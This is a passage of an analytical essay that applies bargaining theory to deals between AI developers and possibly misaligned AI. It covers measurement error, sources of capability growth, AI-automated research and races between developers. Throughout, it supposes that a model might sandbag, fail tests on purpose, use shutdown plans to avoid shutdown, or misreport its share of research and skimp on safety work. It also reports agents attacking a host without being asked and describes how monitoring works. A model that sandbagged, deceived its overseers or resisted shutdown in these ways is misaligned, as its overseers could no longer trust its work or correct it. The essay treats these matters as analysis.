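The AI has a harder time seeing what humans are doing than humans have seeing what it is doing. The current model learns about plans to replace or retrain it mostly from what the developer lets it see. If it expects to lose most of its influence, it may act on suspicion, as the rival in Debs and Monteiro's game does. Quietly doing poor work risks little, so even a weak model might well do it when the developer has no plans to replace or retrain it.

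A developer's good record provides only limited reassurance, even if the same managers stay in charge. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a country's leaders may want different things once they are powerful enough to get them, so a signal that would convince a rival if the leaders' intentions were fixed may fail. An AI company's managers could change in the same way.

### Inspection that exposes too much

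Inspection is the obvious remedy, but the two sides may be unable to agree on any. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even though both would save money by not arming. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through great-power arms races before the Second World War, the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War.

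Iraq shows why an innocent state might refuse inspections. Inspectors who could go anywhere to look for weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards worked. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to listen in on his security services. A ruler who feared assassination had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons to hide, but outsiders saw his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

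Close inspection is even more threatening for a misaligned AI. Researchers who could read its goals directly could also find out how to change them, so even an AI that would keep a deal might lose everything it cared about. An AI might therefore refuse inspection without planning to break the deal. Humans would still be right to worry, because an AI that did plan to break it would also refuse.

If a developer let a model read its training schedule, security procedures and shutdown plans, the model could check that nobody was about to replace it, but it could also use those documents to avoid being shut down. Narrower evidence might be enough. The developer could show the model its records of past payments to other models without showing how it monitors those models. Or an outside body could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying, though the AI would have to trust that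 body and would receive its reports through channels the developer controls.

### How well can anyone measure AI?

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability.

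Cheating on tests makes the uncertainty worse. A model may exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, and testers must then decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. METR gave one 2026 model a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. None of these is obviously the right figure for judging how the model would perform in a conflict, where cheating would be allowed.

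Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's strength in a conflict grew in proportion to its time horizon, and that a time horizon of 11 hours corresponded to a 1 per cent chance of winning. On the shallowest of the earlier contest curves (m = 1), 71 hours would mean a chance of about 6 per cent and 270 hours about 20 per cent. On a steeper curve (m = 2), 270 hours would mean about 86 per cent. A developer with the same test results could therefore have a system that is almost harmless or one that would probably win.

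A model may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The study looked at hidden misbehaviour, not skill, but a model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose. Testers can count only the awareness a model reveals, so the true rate may be higher.

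Although such awareness spoils human measurements of AI, it would help with deals. Models that are good at telling tests from real situations should be better at telling real offers from fake ones, and a developer's sincere promise is more useful to a model that can recognise it.

Forecasts of the next model's performance are even less reliable. AISI misjudged how well models released in 2026 would do on Zero Energy, even though it had built the test and knew as much as anyone about how earlier models performed on such tasks.

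### Taking the error out of the step

Measurement error reduces how fast developers can safely go. Suppose developers plan for the next generation to bring the AI side's power to p′, but the true figure may be higher by as much as e. Powell's one-step condition for a deal then becomes

δ(p′ + e) − p ≤ d/(1 − d),

so the highest p′ they can plan for falls by exactly e. The table shows the largest planned gain, in percentage points, starting from p = 0.10 with δ = 0.95.

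| Share that conflict destroys (d) | No error | Next model may be 5 points stronger than planned | 10 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.1 | 1.1 | none |
| 0.10 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.40 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 60.7 |

The margin is largest relative to the limit when conflict would destroy little. At d = 0.05 with an error of 10 points, no step is safe, because even a release that developers expected to add nothing might break the deal.

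An error in today's figure also matters. If humans are 5 points stronger than they think and the next model may be 5 points stronger than planned, the safe gain at d = 0.2 falls from 27 to 17 points. But an error that stays the same from one model to the next does almost no harm. If tests understate both the current model and its successor by 5 points, the measured gain is still right, so the limit hardly moves. Developers should therefore be wary of changing their tests between generations, and of comparing a model that cheated on the tests with one that didn't.

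A steady bias in measuring growth is more serious because it adds up. The earlier speed limit was 3.4 points a year for d = 0.2 and 5 per cent discounting. If tests pick up only two-thirds of the real growth, the limit on measured growth falls to about 2.3 points a year. Errors that are too high as often as too low would partly cancel over several generations.

Balanced errors of this kind can matter even in a single step, because developers usually test a model after training it but before giving it wide access, when they can still act against it. If they find a much larger gain than planned, the human side must decide whether to fight knowing the full gain, and a deal that looked safe on average may fail. If developers learned the size of the gain only after the new model had its full power, they could ignore such errors, because humans would decide based on the average gain they expected.

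Errors in measuring AI capability probably don't balance out. A model can hide an ability it has, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks without cheating, so when testers have ruled out cheating, its true capability is more likely to be above the measured level than below it.

The margin also has to account for how strong the AI believes it is. An AI side that thinks it is 15 points stronger than developers think will hold out for terms to match, even if it is wrong. At d = 0.2, allowing for this cuts the safe gain from 27 points to about 12. If the AI is right and could prove it, humans would know they had to offer more. But a misaligned AI may prefer to hide the proof, since the proof might also persuade humans to stop the next release.

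## How much of AI's growth do developers actually choose?

Leaving a margin for error helps only if developers can aim for a particular gain in power and come fairly close to it. AI capability grows as developers use more computing power to train each model, find better algorithms, train models further on particular tasks, and give them better tools and more time to work. AI systems also now do much of the work of AI research. Developers control some of these sources of growth far more tightly than others.

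### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers have the most control over the computing power used in a training run, because they can set almost any amount in advance and stop the run at any moment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010. They add that data on models trained since 2024 are scarce, so the current rate is uncertain.

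Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Published estimates of this gain range from 1.5 times a year for small-scale pre-training to 10 times a year for the whole training process. (Pre-training is the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) A developer chooses how many researchers to hire and how many experiments they can run, but it can't choose what they discover. It can decline to use a discovery, but its staff will still know about it.

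The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past models that each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) adds about 4.5 points. Fivefold annual growth in training compute therefore adds about 10.5 points a year. Estimates differ on how much algorithmic progress adds.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Points from algorithms | Points from computing | Share of growth that stops if training runs stay the same size |
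|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.6 | 10.5 | 80% |
| 3 times | 7.1 | 10.5 | 59% |
| 10 times | 15.0 | 10.5 | 41% |

The middle row adds up to 17.6 points a year, fairly close to the 15.5 that Anthropic measured for its own models, on its own version of the index, before their recent acceleration. It is also roughly consistent with a guess by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off. He said in a 2023 presentation at Anthropic that about half of AI progress over the previous five years had come from sources other than computing.

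This split treats computing and algorithms as independent, which is probably wrong, because algorithmic progress seems to have been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals computing multiplied by the smaller of computing and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. If a developer holds computing at 100 while algorithmic efficiency triples, capability doesn't change. If the developer then trains a model with ten times the computing, capability jumps 30-fold, compared with tenfold if the algorithms had never improved.

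A limit on computing would therefore work very well until somebody lifted it, and then the stored-up progress would arrive all at once. The limit might also work less well, because researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. Under a limit, they would have reason to look for others.

### Gains after the main training

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Spending on it grew quickly from a low level, which may explain why the pace of progress depends so much on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023 and every 89 days across those since 2024. Time horizons therefore grew 3.6-fold a year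 over the whole period and about 17-fold a year at the recent rate. By June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by giving up only 9 per cent of its other training, but another tenfold increase would take all of its training compute. A cap on total compute would therefore not have prevented the early gains from reinforcement learning, though a developer can adjust or stop these runs as easily as any others.

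Tools and running time are harder to ration. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham (2026) argues that AI agents can improve prompts and the software around a model by cheap trial and error, whereas testing a pre-training change at scale takes a long, expensive run. Customers can make the cheap improvements too, so a released model may keep improving without any work by its developer.

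Running a model for longer can also substitute for training a better one. Estimates from 2023 imply that, for research work, using 16 to 35 per cent more computing at run time is equivalent to gaining one point on the index. Ten times as much run-time computing would therefore add 8 to 15 points, compared with about 15 for a training run ten times as large. The estimates are old and combine separate studies, but they suggest that a developer with a limit on training could recover much of the lost capability by running its models for longer.

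### Predicting the size of a step

Before a large pre-training run, developers usually train a series of smaller models and extend the scaling-law curve, which predicts the large model's error quite well. The plot of the Epoch index against compute has also stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

Capability growth is harder to predict beyond pre-training. Developers have published little about how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power. A single skill can also jump, as success on AISI's Zero Energy test did. Researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress as the growth that extra computing power doesn't explain. These estimates describe past years and may not hold for the next one.

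The uncertainty about algorithms alone could decide whether a deal survives. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 points on the index double the AI side's odds of winning a conflict, though nobody has measured this. Starting from a power of 0.10, a year of fivefold growth in computing takes the AI side to 0.22 if algorithms improve 1.5 times, to 0.27 if they improve 3 times and to 0.39 if they improve 10 times. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stakes, Powell's one-step condition allows a rise to about 0.37, so only the tenfold improvement would exceed the limit.

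A developer that trusted the middle estimate would think it could safely use 13 times as much computing as the year before, but if the highest estimate is right, it can safely use only four times as much. Developers can choose a step in advance, but they would have to base its size on the fastest algorithmic progress they think plausible, and so give up some growth that would have been safe.

### When AI does the research

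AI research done by AI differs from other sources of growth because it comes from the side that is gaining power. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capability to AI progress, while others use it only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up even if developers stopped adding people and computing power. If it would not, a developer can slow growth by holding these inputs steady. Otherwise, the developer has to cut them or switch off the AI systems doing its research.

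The answer depends on the product of three numbers: how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research effort, how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index, and how many points the index rises as algorithms improve. Growth sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third to 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. For growth to sustain itself, each extra point would then have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

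Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's staff reported being 4 times as productive with AI after its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower than 9 per cent. They also think it has been rising.

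A loop below the threshold can still speed up growth substantially. At 9 per cent a point, the product is about 0.56, so each gain in algorithms eventually leads to a further gain a little over half as large, and so on. The total is about 2.3 times the original gain. Developers in this position still control the pace, but each decision to add researchers or computing has more than twice the effect it would have without the loop.

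The loop might also stop because AI may be able to improve only part of the process. If that part uses half of the computing in a training run, improving it can at most double the run's efficiency. Research may also need more computing for experiments, or data that AI can't easily produce. Even a short burst of growth could still break a deal if it came within a single generation.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the economy. Even this narrower acceleration would be worrying in a conflict between humans and AI. Hacking would probably be among the skills that improved fastest, because a successful break-in is also easy to check.

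### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, so nearly all of the rise took five months. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude did at least large parts of the work on more than 90 per cent of the research, but that none of it was fully autonomous.

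These are the company's own figures, and Claude helped to produce them. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents to list about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how staff had done them, and a third rated the AI's contribution. The figures may be accurate, but a misaligned model doing this work would have a reason to understate its own share.

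The share of activities that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of progress. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come mostly from work that people and AI do together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly said that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI measured all this itself,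 and it warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures.

Other evidence from companies is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code, and the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. In a different test, models chose a better next research step than people 64 per cent of the time, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had picked 129 moments at which the human choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also did not say how much of its recent progress came from AI research and how much from computing, data or people.

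### An outside measurement

The newest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study that depends on data Anthropic supplied. METR published it on 5 November after 11 weeks of access to internal results, staff and unreleased models. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

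On these figures, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so AI speeds up its progress by a factor of roughly 1.6. This fits what Anthropic said in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

There are several reasons for caution:

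- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.
- According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.
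- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

If the central estimate is right, it matters a lot for a deal. In the earlier illustration, a year at Anthropic's old pace of 15.5 points raises the AI side's power from 0.10 to 0.25. A year at 1.9 times that pace raises it to 0.46 instead, well above 0.37, the highest level a deal could survive.

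The evidence that growth has begun to sustain itself is still weak. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the models gained about 10 points in that time, or four months' growth at the new pace, productivity rose about 7 per cent per point, less than the 15 per cent needed for growth to sustain itself. The staff's estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had earlier found that people are bad at judging such gains.

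The acceleration surprised informed people. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR later found roughly that. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration because it shows up clearly only with unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October.

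### What developers could still stop

OpenAI and Anthropic say their people still set the direction of research. The companies could also slow research by taking AI agents off it, which by METR's figures would cut Anthropic's current pace by nearly two-fifths. This becomes harder the longer they wait, because people lose the habit of working without agents. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with failing experiments because so few came.

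Human review also slows AI's growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so a company in a hurry has a reason to loosen it. Much of the oversight is already automatic. Anthropic says a monitor checks every action before its agents carry it out. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

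Control over computing may be the strongest control developers still have. By one estimate, final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. If AIs that do research can't make progress without experiments, whoever allocates the chips still sets the pace, however good the AIs' ideas are. If they can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder, a limit on chips would slow them much less. Whitfill and another economist tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

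Even a firm limit on one use of chips can just shift the computing to other uses. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models, and the computing they used for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of OpenAI's computing for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

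The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks. Companies that cross a threshold would get incentives to move computing resources and talent to other work, such as running existing models for customers. But more copies and wider use also give the AI side power, so moving chips to that work would prevent only part of the shift in power toward AI.

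Rules of this kind depend on someone noticing that a company has crossed the line. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Misaligned AI researchers could also change the pace without taking over any decisions. They could work hard on capability and do poor safety work, and a developer who tracked only the speed of progress would see nothing wrong. Anthropic says that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the computing for research that AI carried out. Developers can raise safety's share at any time, but AI would still do much of the safety work.

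## Can one developer slow down while its rivals do not?

A developer that shrinks its training runs or stops using AI agents in its research slows progress only on its own models. The calculations so far have treated the human side as one party, but developers compete with one another, and so do their countries. Each might want AI capabilities to grow slowly and still have good reason not to slow down first.

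### One concession, two opponents

Chadefaux proves that two sides never need to fight if they can bargain over the sources of their power, but this result fails once there is a third player. In his three-player game, B is growing stronger than C and must give up some territory now to keep C from attacking. B also borders A, and the land it gives up would have helped it against A too. The game lasts two periods. In each, A and B divide one territory, and then B and C divide another. A side's chance of winning a war depends on how much land each of the two sides held in the previous period, and the winner keeps the disputed territory until the end.

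B would rather fight C than buy peace when

a > q·w + (1 − q)·l + K/δ.

A's chance of beating B is a if B has made peace with C, w if B has fought C and won, and l if B has fought C and lost. B beats C with probability q, and K is the total B and C would lose in a war.

With q = 0.7, w = 0.2, l = 0.8, K = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.49. If peace with C requires concessions so large that A's chance against B rises to 0.70, B fights C, even though both would lose by it and neither is hiding anything. If A's chance would rise only to 0.45, B keeps the peace. Chadefaux adds that each further neighbour makes concessions more harmful to the side making them. With two neighbours like A, B would fight rather than make the concession it barely accepted at 0.45, because that concession would now hurt it twice.

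A developer is in a position like B's, with its own AI in C's place and rival developers in A's. The comparison is loose, because the developer is losing power to its AI and slows down mainly to protect itself. But like B, it would have to give up capability for the sake of a deal, and it sells that same capability in competition with its rivals. Suppose its market position is worth 0.50 at full speed and 0.35 if it slows down alone, and full speed carries a 20 per cent chance of a conflict with its AI that would halve its position. Full speed then has an expected value of 0.45, so the developer doesn't slow down. The chance of conflict would have to exceed 60 per cent for slowing alone to be worthwhile. If its rivals slowed too and it kept its 0.50, slowing would be worthwhile at any level of risk.

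Chadefaux assumed that A and C have no dealings with each other and that nobody forms alliances, and he called both assumptions unrealistic. Neither assumption fits AI, because a takeover by one company's model would also harm its rivals. The rivals therefore have some reason to want that company to slow down, and perhaps to slow down with it.

### Racing on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between developers that don't cooperate. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1,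 a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1.

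The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. It can make the race safer when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

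In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With five teams and µ = 2, the average lead is a third, so a leader with that lead who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) takes a third of the possible precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that researchers were effectively ignorant of how close they were to powerful AI. Developers now publish test scores with most new models, so the last column probably describes them better.

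One team slowing down alone barely lowers the chance of disaster here. When five teams with e = 1 don't know any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one of them takes full precautions instead, its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3, but the chance of disaster falls only from 60 per cent to 58. If all five took full precautions, there would be no disaster.

The result depends on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their systems to be useful, and another wanted to add a government regulator to the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a stronger version of the first reader's point when he describes a "race to the top". In his account, people join Anthropic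 because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. If safety attracts talented staff, it raises a team's score as well as lowering it.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company which has to stay near the front to have this influence also pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. His mechanism seems most believable for practices that don't slow a company down much, such as letting in outside evaluators, and least believable for pace itself.

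### How long would a lead last?

In the race model, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

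The table shows how long a developer would stay ahead if it slowed down while its rivals kept their pace.

| Lead | Stops completely | Half pace | Three-quarters pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years |

Some leads would last longer than this. Followers learn from the leader, and some train their models on its outputs, so they might slow down when it does. But if AI speeds up AI research, a leader that slows down also gives up some of its future speed.

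Either way, the time is short compared with the earlier example's nearly eleven years, which is how long AI power had to take to rise from 0.10 to 0.60 for a deal to survive. If a rival's model makes the same gain on the original schedule, the human side still loses that power, but to a different AI.

A few months are still useful for other things, such as testing a finished model more thoroughly before giving it wide access, or fixing a security hole that would let it escape. In late November, Anthropic announced it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, for work of this kind. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek business report, says the company's shares rose 5 per cent that day, after an unsettled first week on the stock market. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem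 to have thought the delay ruinous.

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic had already decided in February that it would no longer promise to pause when it lacked a significant lead.

### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei (2026) had called for a joint slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

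He also said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

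An agreement to slow down looks a lot like a cartel, so the companies may need the law changed first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the US government to exempt the talks from antitrust law. It also objects that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do on its own was to let others watch, which isn't slowing down. The six-week delay partly answers that objection.

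Evaluators could still do a lot to make a joint limit hold, because developers have much less reason to break a promise about pace when others are sure to notice.

Rivals replied quickly and mostly approved. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little for a deal with AI, because a model used inside the company may have more access than one on sale. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry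 didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

None of these replies committed a company to a particular pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Governments were less receptive to slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. Axios reported that a few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States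 had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue. Amodei welcomed the channel. It might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to pass a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. If a new generation arrives every four months, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model about 106 days to work on the next one, and a 90-day wait leaves it about 30.

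Older models could keep helping during the waiting period, and the rule would not limit computing power or human researchers. So the waiting period limits only the most worrying source of growth. Amodei's outline would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, which could slow the other sources. The proposal will go to a Congress that Democrats take over in January, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and to a president who has already rejected it.

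### Whom would a slower race favour?

One objection to a joint slowdown is that it benefits the leader most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If every company halves its pace, a gap that would have taken four months to close takes eight. This advantage to Anthropic doesn't make slowing a bad idea, but it explains why a company in third place might refuse unless it got something in return, such as a later start for its own limits.

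Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for the largest developers to protect them, because they can afford the lawyers. Licences and paperwork do carry that risk. A simple limit on how soon a new model may do AI research would be harder to shape to favour one company, though somebody would still have to decide when to extend it.

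Other critics think the plan is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think it wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Bargaining theory partly supports them, since a credible low ceiling on AI power would make pace matter much less. But a permanent ban has to bind every developer, including those abroad, and one exception could undo it. Amodei calls a stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

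That worry also undermines his timetable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a slowdown confined to democratic countries that gained the "extra year or two" he hopes for would use up the whole lead, and perhaps twice as much. His plan could work only if China slowed as well, or if the restrictions he supports on chip exports, model theft and copying made the gap much wider. The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, has read the plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto.

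### Pace between states

A country's developers also affect how safe other countries feel. *Demonstrating Restraint* (by Patell and Guest) describes the danger that an adversary might act early because it expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage through AI and use it to end the adversary's independence. The paper doubts that such an advantage is possible, but the danger depends on whether other governments fear it, and they may not distinguish between a company and its government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an extension of American state power.

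Suppose that an adversary now enjoys half the flow of benefits, has even odds in a war today, and would get nothing from next period on if the United States gained the advantage and used it. If δ = 0.95 and a war would destroy 80 per cent of everything, then by a rough calculation the adversary does better by attacking only if it thinks the United States is more than 84 per cent likely to gain and use the advantage. That threshold falls to 53 per cent if the war would destroy half, and to about 11 per cent if the conflict would destroy only a tenth. This is perhaps why sabotage is a more plausible danger than nuclear war, although sabotage would rarely settle the contest as a war might.

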